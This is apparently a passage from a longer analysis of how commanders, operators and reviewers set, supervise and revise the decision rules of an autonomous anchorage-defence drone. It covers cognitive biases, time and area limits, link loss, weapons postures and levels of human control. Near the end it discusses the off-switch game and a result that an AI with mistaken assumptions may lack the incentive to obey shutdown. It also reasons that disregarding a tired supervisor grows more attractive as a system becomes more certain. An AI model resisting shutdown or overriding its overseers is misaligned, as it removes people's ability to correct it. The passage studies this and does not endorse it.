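Listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing can reduce framing effects. In 2008 Sammy Almashat and colleagues had students do this for cancer treatments. The wording of the statistics affected the choices of a comparison group but not those of the students who made lists. A commander could list the advantages and disadvantages of attacking and of holding fire before choosing a number for the rule.

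Asking the question in several forms is only a partial remedy. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) gave people the same problem in both frames. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were more consistent between the two, but the first frame they saw influenced them as much as it influenced the others. The second answer may therefore repeat the first. It would be safer to have different staff officers ask the commander different forms of the question on separate occasions, and to show the commander any contradictions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason to ask about a few well-chosen boats instead of fifty.

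Köbis and colleagues tested written warnings in delegation to language models. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped somewhat, but the most effective message explicitly prohibited misreporting the die roll and came at the end of the user's instructions. They also recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. The equivalent for the drone is a fixed minimum such as 0.80.

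Evidence that rehearsal helps people write better rules is mixed. When Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967, he had participants play live before writing their plans. The survey by Brandts and Charness gives some support for this order, since only one comparison with repeated decisions found a clear difference between advance and live choices, against three with a single decision. But practice can also introduce error. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who learn about a gamble by sampling its outcomes tend to give rare events too little weight, while people who read the probabilities tend to give them too much. One reason is that small samples often miss the rare event. If a commander watches the simulated drone attack twelve boats, each with a 0.92 probability of being hostile, there is a 37% chance that all twelve are hostile. With thirty boats the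 chance is still 8%. The staff could avoid this by making two of every 25 simulated boats harmless.

The effect of an unpleasant experience may also fade quickly. In experiments published in 2011, Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein asked people to judge harsh interrogation methods. Participants with an arm in ice water thought that exposing prisoners to cold was more painful and less acceptable than other participants did. Those who had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier judged it much as if they had never felt the cold. A commander who sinks a fishing boat in a simulation may need to set the weights while the reaction lasts and confirm them later when calm.

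## Biases in people who supervise and revise the rules

From noon until the radio link fails at 16:00, an operator ashore can watch the anchorage drone's camera feed and call off an attack. After the patrol, reviewers decide whether the drone should fly with the same rule the next day. The operator and the reviewers are there to catch mistakes, but they also make predictable mistakes themselves.

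### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong output. For example, the drone rates a boat at 0.92, and the operator lets the attack go ahead even though the camera shows fishing nets on the deck. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission. If the drone rates a hostile boat at 0.40 and raises no alert, an operator who would have spotted the boat unaided may never look at it.

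More reliable machines can make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which reported that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has checked fifty alerts and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. But checks can be valuable even if they rarely change the outcome. If the drone's estimates are accurate, reliable checks on 100 boats rated at 0.92 would confirm about 92 of the alerts and save about eight harmless crews.

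The opposite error is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence faster after the algorithm's mistakes than after a person's. In the anchorage, the operator might see the drone flag a harmless pilot boat and overrule every alert for the rest of the afternoon. But even if the drone's estimates are perfectly accurate, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the first five boats rated at 0.92 is harmless, so one visible mistake is very weak evidence of a fault.

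### Watching for hours

Supervision also gets worse the longer a person watches. In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and responded when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. The anchorage operator watches mostly harmless boats for four hours.

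Wood and Rebera list other reasons why a supervisor may be unable to intervene, including not understanding the system well enough and having too little time to react. ARI, an American advocacy group, claims that automation bias and short decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. This minimum would mainly help operators who were alert and had more to check than the number 0.92.

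The supervisor's other sources of information may matter more than the time allowed. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece from Stanford FSI, suggests that oversight may be illusory if the human relies on the same inputs as the machine. An operator looking at the drone's camera image might notice nets that the software missed. But if poor light has misled both, only separate information, such as a call from the harbour master, is likely to reveal the mistake.

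Some supervisors also feel they ought to act. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) studied 286 penalty kicks in professional football and found that goalkeepers dived left or right about 94% of the time. They saved a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre and about one in seven when they dived. The researchers suggest that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal while standing still because they are expected to dive. An operator whose job is to protect ships may likewise feel worse if a boat gets through after they did nothing.

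This action bias seems to contradict the vaccine experiments, in which people preferred harm caused by inaction. The difference may come from what people think their role requires. The system's default also matters. An operator who hesitates spares the boat if the drone needs approval to attack, but lets the attack go ahead if the drone attacks unless someone stops it.

### Experiments with advice from a machine

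*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

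In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They also scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise with a little background and fall with a lot, because people who know a little about a subject often overestimate their understanding. Their statistical model fitted that pattern. Participants with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for those with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice (over 25%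 of the time) than people with perfect practice scores (18%).

These percentages don't measure automation bias directly, because they count switches to right and wrong answers alike. A rate of 25% could be better than 16% if most of the switches corrected mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether people used the advice correctly. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This is better evidence that experience helps, although few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both questions about AI knowledge correctly.

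Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analysed right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

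Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better results, but their comparison can't isolate its effect. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets took it three years later and knew more about AI. They were also students earning a small course bonus, and nobody was in danger. The experiment could test only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether cadets would notice a hostile boat that the drone had failed to flag.

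The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which it counts as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The totals used to calculate it roughly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. A participant who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then be counted as having rejected correct advice.

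In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted an AI system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left people some control, or was subject to international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that officers defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems on paper, but an officer who prefers human control in a survey may still accept a wrong alert at the end of a long watch.

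### Heller's idealised human

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and sets emotion aside. In a Human Rights Watch scenario, a soldier meets a frightened mother whose children are running about with toy guns. Human Rights Watch expects a person to recognise the game and a machine to see a threat. Heller changes the soldier to a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. In his version the boys are fifteen, their guns look real, and there is fighting all around. A person could still understand what was happening, but Heller thinks this recruit would very probably make a serious mistake.

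He supports this with decades of research. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they couldn't positively identify as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot at surrendering suspects in almost one case in five. Operators of Patriot air-defence systems judged the same aircraft differently depending on whether misleading information arrived early or late. Naval air-warfare officers ignored how common different kinds of aircraft were and favoured evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

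According to Heller, training people out of these habits has mostly failed. Telling them about biases doesn't reliably help, and techniques such as considering the opposite of one's first conclusion take time that soldiers rarely have. He therefore doubts that human control would make autonomous weapons safer. A supervisor has the same weaknesses as a soldier and is also prone to automation bias.

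This is a strong objection to assuming that human decisions are careful. It doesn't establish that a machine would do better, because most of these studies tested people without giving a machine the same task. Heller's claim that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers is a prediction about technology. Wood and Rebera think that experienced people can notice morally important features of a situation that nobody could have written into a rule. These claims can both be true, since the lieutenant in the patrol boat may be the only one who would recognize the importance of a man bailing water with his hat, but may be too frightened to see him.

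### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. Heller cites an analysis that attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The captain had tentatively concluded that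 the aircraft was hostile and kept to that view, although crew members suggested more than once that it might be an airliner.

Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe this as a crew rejecting a correct identification by Aegis. The system had the right altitude and code, but the ship's label for the aircraft was "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew misread good data, and the displays made this easy to do because the large screens didn't show altitude. The inquiry recommended changing them so that they could.

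In the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, by contrast, the crew accepted a wrong classification. Telling crews to trust the machine more, which might have saved Flight 655, would not have prevented this shootdown.

An automatic rule that used the recorded altitude and transponder code might have spared the airliner. But the officers who wrote the rule might have told the system to attack any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and ignored repeated warnings, as Flight 655 did. The system would then have shot down the airliner even if no one had misread a screen.

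### The same error in every engagement

Heller himself insists that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out rules that people programmed earlier. If so, replacing the soldier moves human error to the moment when someone writes the rule. That helps because the anchorage commander at 07:00 isn't under fire, can ask a lawyer, and can change a number after seeing what it implies. Techniques that soldiers lack the time to use are also more practical in an office. But an error in the rule recurs wherever the rule applies, which is the danger CNAS saw in identical software.

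Suppose forty human crews each meet a similar fishing boat, and each crew independently has a 10% chance of attacking it. On average they attack four boats, and the chance that they attack ten or more is about one in 200. Now suppose forty drones share one rule, and there is a 10% chance that its author defined hostile boats in a way that includes fishing boats. The average is still four, but there is a 10% chance that the drones attack all forty.

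Human errors are not fully independent, since forty crews may have heard the same alarming briefing. A shared rule is also easier to repair, because one correction fixes every drone that can receive it. How the shared rule compares with human crews therefore depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices the first mistake and whether the drones are still in contact, and also on the reviewers.

### Attachment to the existing rule

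William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people favour an option more when it is described as the current arrangement. In one of their problems, about how to invest an inheritance, more participants chose an investment if the money was already in it. If reviewers of the drone's rule have the same bias, they will tend to keep the current threshold of 0.90, just as they would have tended to keep 0.95 if that had been the current one.

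Reviewers can have good reasons to keep a rule. Crews know how the drone behaves, and every change risks new mistakes. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to separate such reasons from mere attachment. A reviewer who thinks that raising or lowering the threshold would be bad should be able to explain why the present number is best. "It has worked so far" would explain it only if the record were long enough for reviewers to distinguish one threshold from another.

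### Judging a rule by its results

A short run of uses without an error is usually weak evidence that a rule is sound. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in one case in 50, judged by what the commander would have wanted on the information available at the time. It has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting through 20 uses without an error, so reviewers will probably see a perfect record. A rule that is wrong in only one case in 500 has about a 96% chance. Twenty uses without an error are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the better rule. Reviewers would need to see about 150 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the worse rule fail at least once.

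The record may also make the rule look more accurate than it is. A sunk boat can leave nothing to identify its crew. If the staff count every sunk boat as hostile unless somebody proves otherwise, they will miss many of the rule's mistakes.

Bad results can also mislead reviewers, an effect called outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more highly if the patient survived than if he died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases. Even if the drone's estimates are accurate, when it attacks 20 boats rated at 0.92 there is an 81% chance that at least one is harmless. A commander who chose weights of 9 to 1 accepted that risk in advance, knowingly or not.

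Reviewers who condemn the threshold after a fishing crew is first killed may therefore be reacting to bad luck. But the deaths may also help the commander understand for the first time what the 0.90 threshold meant. That is a good reason to ask again about the weights, as long as the reviewers would also have asked after a lucky result.

Hindsight also distorts people's judgment of what was foreseeable. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it ended, giving different groups different endings. When asked how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand, these participants gave a higher probability to the one they had been told was true. They were largely unaware that being told an ending had influenced them.

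A reviewer who knows that a drone attacked a fishing boat may look at the drone's last image and see nets that seem unmistakable, when they might have taken them for a tarpaulin before knowing the outcome. Knowing the outcome could distort a human crew's memories in the same way, but the drone's log contains the original image and the estimate from 18:30, so reviewers can judge both before they learn what the boat was.

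### Small departures

A rule can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The original design didn't allow for this, but each flight had come back safely, so managers and engineers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

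In the anchorage, the drift might begin when staff lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 on a tense evening. Nothing goes wrong, so 0.88 becomes normal. Three more cuts of 0.02 bring it to 0.82. Each step looks trivial, but the loss ratio implied by the threshold has fallen from 9 to about 4.6. The drone now acts as if a harmless boat mattered roughly half as much as the commander originally said. Perhaps no reviewer approved that overall change, because each compared the new threshold only with the previous one.

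Outcome bias contributes to the drift, because a few uneventful patrols after each reduction seem to confirm that the reduction was safe. Comparing every proposed threshold with the last one the commander explicitly justified, however long ago, would show the total change.

### Blame and honest reporting

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they hear about, and people are less likely to report mistakes they expect to be blamed for. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island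 nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, fits the pattern. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that the software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

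Elish describes a common risk, but it does not happen after every accident, and blame can also go elsewhere. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that people who see AI as increasingly human may hold the machine responsible, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". Lushenko expects those leaders to face penalties, up to removal from office or command, if they lose a war after following a machine's advice. After the Vincennes shootdown, the inquiry attributed the mistake mainly to the crew and found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

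The anchorage operator is easy to blame. If the drone attacks a fishing boat, investigators will find that the operator had a button to stop it. They may pay less attention to the operator being in the third hour of the watch and the alert lasting only eight seconds. An operator who expects to be blamed has a reason not to report near misses, such as an attack called off at the last moment or a doubtful one that happened to hit a hostile boat.

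When operators don't report errors, a bad rule looks better than it is. If the rule is wrong in one case in 50 but operators report only half of the errors, reviewers will see no errors in 20 uses about 82% of the time, compared with 67% if every error were reported. The drone's log would supply some of the missing information, but it can't record that the operator saw the nets and hesitated.

Civil aviation has dealt with this partly by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A military could offer similar protection for near misses and honest errors. It could not protect people who report any attack whatsoever, because some attacks on civilians are crimes, and operators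 may not know whether the attack they are reporting was one.

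## Designing rules that expire, stop and ask

Reviewers can correct a bad rule between patrols, but nobody can reach the anchorage drone after 16:00. Until it returns, the only safeguards against an outdated rule are those its writers built in before take-off. Each safeguard also makes the drone less useful on evenings when the rule is right, so a commander needs to know by how much.

### Limits on time, area, target and number

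A limit caps the damage whatever the cause. If the rule expires at 20:00, the attacks stop then, even if nobody foresaw the fishing fleet or the change of commander.

| Limit | What it prevents in the anchorage | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time: no attacks after 20:00 | Attacks in defence of ships that have sailed | A ship that leaves late has no protection from the drone |
| Area: no attacks outside the patrol area | Attacks on traffic in the next bay | Attackers can gather just outside the line |
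| Target type: only small, fast craft | An attack on a ferry | Attackers can use a stolen ferry |
| Number: two attacks, then a human must confirm | The sinking of a whole fishing fleet | The third boat in a real attack gets past the drone |

The anchorage rule has no limit on the number of attacks. If its description of a hostile boat also fit fishing boats, and a fleet of twelve came home, a drone with enough ammunition could sink all twelve. A limit of two attacks per drone would save ten of them. But forty drones with that limit could still make eighty attacks. A shared limit would prevent that, as long as the drones could communicate well enough to keep a common count.

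Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to keep to a time limit, an area and other constraints that fit its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask an operator, and if the radio has failed, it can only break off.

This requirement doesn't help at 18:30, because the boat is inside the area, the deadline hasn't passed, and the drone has no sign that the commander's intentions have changed. The directive also sets no maximum duration, so a six-month patrol could comply if the commander intended it to last that long.

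Several of the directive's other design requirements are meant to let people intervene. Operators need a display they can understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon stays within its limits and works against enemies who adapt. Scharre points out that this is softer than the 2012 wording, "ensure". Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added design constraints but complained that key terms were still ambiguous and that officials could still waive some senior reviews.

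Limits can go out of date too. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may then hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and Tan thinks this would arguably break the link to the original human judgment. A limit to "any tank in this valley" would last longer, but it would also cover tanks that no person had looked at.

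### Permission that runs out

The law has long required some mines to expire. A Hague Convention of 1907 allows an unanchored contact mine at sea only if it becomes harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel landmines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. These mines expire whether or not circumstances have changed, so no one has to notice a change.

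A drone's permission to attack can be more flexible than a mine's, because the commander can renew it while the radio works. Suppose that each hour there is a 2% chance of a change that would make the commander want a different rule, although real changes would not arrive at a steady rate. By 18:30, a rule last confirmed at 07:00 has about a 21% chance of being outdated. If the commander confirmed it again at 16:00, just before the link failed, the chance is about 5%. If each confirmation lasts two hours, the drone would lose its authority to attack at 18:00 and would then only watch the boat.

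If the boat is hostile, the expired permission puts the ships at risk. A permission may also lapse because the commander is asleep, wounded or busy with another attack. And a commander who has to renew it every two hours may start doing so without thinking, which extends the permission but provides no new information about what the commander wants.

Designers also have to decide which parts of a rule should expire. If the whole rule expired at 18:00, the ban on firing near the town quay would expire with it. It is safer for permissions to expire by default and for prohibitions to last until somebody cancels them.

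Expiry matters most when nobody is checking whether a system still works as intended. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so that number may fall.

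Time limits can also speed up a decision. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons. Under the order, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay. The order covers getting equipment to units and does not change the rules for using it. But a cautious fleet commander might similarly approve a rule for one evening much sooner than one for the whole year.

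### When the link fails

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost its communications link, would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen. The 2023 version dropped this wording. But it requires a review of weapons with an autonomous mode, with some exceptions, so a weapon built to start choosing its own targets when jammed would usually need senior approval.

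The White House memorandum that ordered the latest update to the directive may be stricter than it looks. It requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is designed to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Under a literal reading, the anchorage drone stops meeting that definition at 16:00. The memorandum probably wasn't meant to ban every weapon that can lose radio contact, since it was also written to speed up adoption, but the update will have to explain how the requirement applies to such weapons.

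Designers can program a drone to fly home if it loses contact, and large military drones commonly have a preset route for this. That avoids a mistaken attack but leaves the ships unguarded. The drone could instead stay and watch, which would record what happens and might deter an attacker who doesn't know it can't fire. Designers could also let it finish only an attack that a person has already approved. Tan describes how earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link. With this approach a person still chooses the target, but the drone can't respond to a new boat, and nobody can call off the attack if children appear on deck. The anchorage drone keeps following its stored rule, so it gives the ships the most protection but is also the most likely to act on outdated instructions.

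A broken link is also some evidence of an attack. Suppose that attackers come on 2% of evenings and that the link fails on 80% of those evenings, because they jam it, but on only 5% of ordinary ones. After a failure, the chance that an attack is under way rises from 2% to about 25%, although about three in four failures still happen when there is no attack. The drone is therefore more likely to be needed when the commander cannot correct its rule, and its instructions may be less reliable as a result.

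Tightening the rule in steps is a reasonable compromise. The drone could keep its 0.90 threshold for an hour after losing contact, require 0.95 for the next hour, and then only watch. Brief radio failures would then hardly matter, and the boat at 18:30 would go unharmed. But an attacker who learned the timetable could jam the link for two hours before setting out.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

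Air-defence commanders can already change how much they delegate with a single word. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they haven't identified as friendly. Changing the order from tight to free therefore lets crews fire at unidentified aircraft, although the law still forbids them to shoot at what they believe is an airliner.

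Commanders can apply a posture to one area or one kind of aircraft, and crews know beforehand what each word means. The anchorage drone could store several versions of its rule in the same way. If news of the fishing fleet had arrived at 15:50, the commander would have had little time to reconsider any weights but could have sent "hold". "Weapons free" would be a poor choice for the anchorage at any time, because most unidentified boats there are harmless.

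The stricter postures let an unidentified attacker come closer before anyone may fire. They also need adapting for a machine. A crew under weapons hold can defend itself, but a drone's designers would have to decide whether "self-defence" covers the drone, the ships or neither. Covering the drone would be hard to justify, since it could mean killing people to save an uncrewed aircraft.

A posture also depends on correct identification. Weapons tight would not necessarily have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot battery had classified it as an enemy missile. The machine's settings must also match the posture. According to *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, the Patriot unit that shot down the American Hornet ten days later was ordered to ready its launchers. Its superiors meant this as preparation, but the system was in an automatic firing mode and fired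 once the launchers were ready. A commander who sends "hold" to a drone needs confirmation that the drone has changed its behaviour.

### What an answer is worth

A referral condition is worthwhile only if the human's answer could improve the decision by more than the wait would cost.

For the boat rated at 0.40, C, the loss from attacking a harmless boat, is set at 20. The drone's data include the possibility that evacuees will board one of the ships but not whether they have, and it treats the two cases as equally likely. B, the loss from sparing a hostile boat, is therefore equally likely to be 1 or 50.

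| | Evacuees ashore (B = 1) | Evacuees aboard (B = 50) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | 0.4 | 20 | 10.2 |
| Attack | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.4 | 12 | 6.2 |

Without an answer, the drone should hold fire, which gives an expected loss of 10.2. If it learns B first, it holds fire when the evacuees are ashore and attacks when they are aboard, which reduces the expected loss to 6.2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the delay adds less than 4 to the expected loss.

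The calculation leaves out the law. A fixed minimum of 0.80 for any attack would rule out attacking this boat whatever the commander answered. The question would then be worth asking only if the answer could lead to another action, such as sending a patrol boat to investigate.

At 0.92, an attack is possible and asking helps less. Attacking has an expected loss of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. If B were known, the drone would hold fire when the evacuees are ashore, for a loss of 0.92, and attack when they are aboard, for a loss of 1.6. The average is 1.26, so an instant answer reduces the expected loss by only 0.34.

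The loss from delay can easily exceed that. If the evacuees are aboard and the answer comes too late for the drone to attack, the expected loss is 0.92 × 50 = 46 instead of 1.6. Asking about the boat at 0.92 is worthwhile only if the chance of being too late is below about 1.5%. At 0.40 the drone would have held fire anyway, so a late answer does no more harm than not asking.

Designers can use the same method to choose the range of probabilities in which the drone should ask. If each request adds a loss of 1, for the operator's time and the risk of revealing the drone's position, asking is worthwhile between about 0.31 and 0.86. Within that range, the 0.80 minimum means that an answer about the evacuees could change whether the drone attacks only between 0.80 and 0.86. Situations not described in the rule, such as a boat firing distress flares, need their own referral conditions because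 nobody has assigned losses to them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, gives a more general argument for deferring to people. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human either permit it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows how much the action is worth to them. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is at least as good for the robot as either alternative, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

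The boat at 0.40 fits this game if holding fire takes the place of switching off. Attacking is better than holding fire by 8 if the evacuees are aboard and worse by 11.6 if they are ashore. Attacking immediately is therefore worth −1.8 on average, and holding fire is worth 0 by definition. If the drone defers, the commander permits the attack when it is worth 8 and stops it otherwise, so deferring is worth 4 on average. Asking saved the same amount in the earlier calculation.

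The benefit of asking shrinks if the commander makes mistakes or the drone is more certain. If the commander gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, the benefit falls from 4 to about 2, and at an error rate of about 41% it disappears. If the drone assigns only a 10% chance to the evacuees being aboard, asking even a perfect commander has a benefit of just 0.8, and a commander who is wrong about 7% of the time is no help. The case for disregarding a tired supervisor therefore grows stronger as the system becomes more certain.

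A drone that stores only the finished threshold has no uncertainty about B, so this calculation would never give it a reason to ask. Its designers have to store the range of values the commander might hold. They might also widen that range as the instruction ages, so that the drone's uncertainty about the commander's wishes grows while it is out of contact.

The range itself can be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) examines a related model, in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping them, and shows that a system with mistaken assumptions may lack the incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the drone's designers never considered evacuees, it may be confident when it shouldn't be. Fixed referral conditions are a useful backup because they don't depend on the drone calculating that it should ask. The off-switch game also assumes that the human is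 available and that waiting does no harm, so it supports asking before 16:00 much more strongly than it supports anything the drone could do afterwards.

### Levels of human control

How much a person should have to approve depends on the weapon and where it operates. In 2021 the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a graded approach with five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

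| Level | Who does what | In the anchorage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An operator finds the boat on camera and fires |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The drone shows three boats and the operator picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The drone proposes an attack and waits |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | The drone from noon to 16:00 |
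| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The drone after 16:00 |

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to catch errors that safety mechanisms miss, to remain legally accountable, and to make the moral decision about killing. They would require level 1 or 2 by default. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules based on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people chose during planning, since an operator would mainly have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. It might also be enough for targets with people inside if the weapon operates where there are no civilians, as on parts of the high seas. They reject level 5 unless the time and area are so limited that each targeting decision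 clearly traces to a person.

Under this scheme, the anchorage drone would have too little human control all day. The boat has people in it and civilians sail nearby, so a person would have to choose each target. That would catch many outdated rules, because the operator would know about the fishing fleet even if the drone's rules didn't account for it.

The Dutch government had taken the more permissive view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this may work for fixed targets but not for weapons that search for new ones. Their example is Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. During that time, the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. The objection is persuasive for long searches in populated areas but much weaker for a two-minute search over open water.

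The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also called for new legal limits in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable by design and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it suggests limits on duration, area and scale, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. It also suggests allowing only targets that are military by nature, and only in situations without civilians. Both restrictions would be hard to meet with the anchorage drone. A warship is military by nature, but a small unlit boat becomes a military target only because of what its crew is doing. Unlike Amoroso and Tamburrini, the ICRC doesn't propose that high levels of human control apply wherever states haven't agreed otherwise.

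These limits have military drawbacks, since a weapon that needs approval for each target needs a working communications link and loses time. By contrast, under the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, NDTV reports. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

Militaries have sometimes accepted the drawbacks of having a person choose the target. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, within an area its operator had set. This didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser. Afghanistan was a comparatively easy case because the Taliban had no aircraft and little ability to jam British signals.

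### Decoys, jamming and tired supervisors

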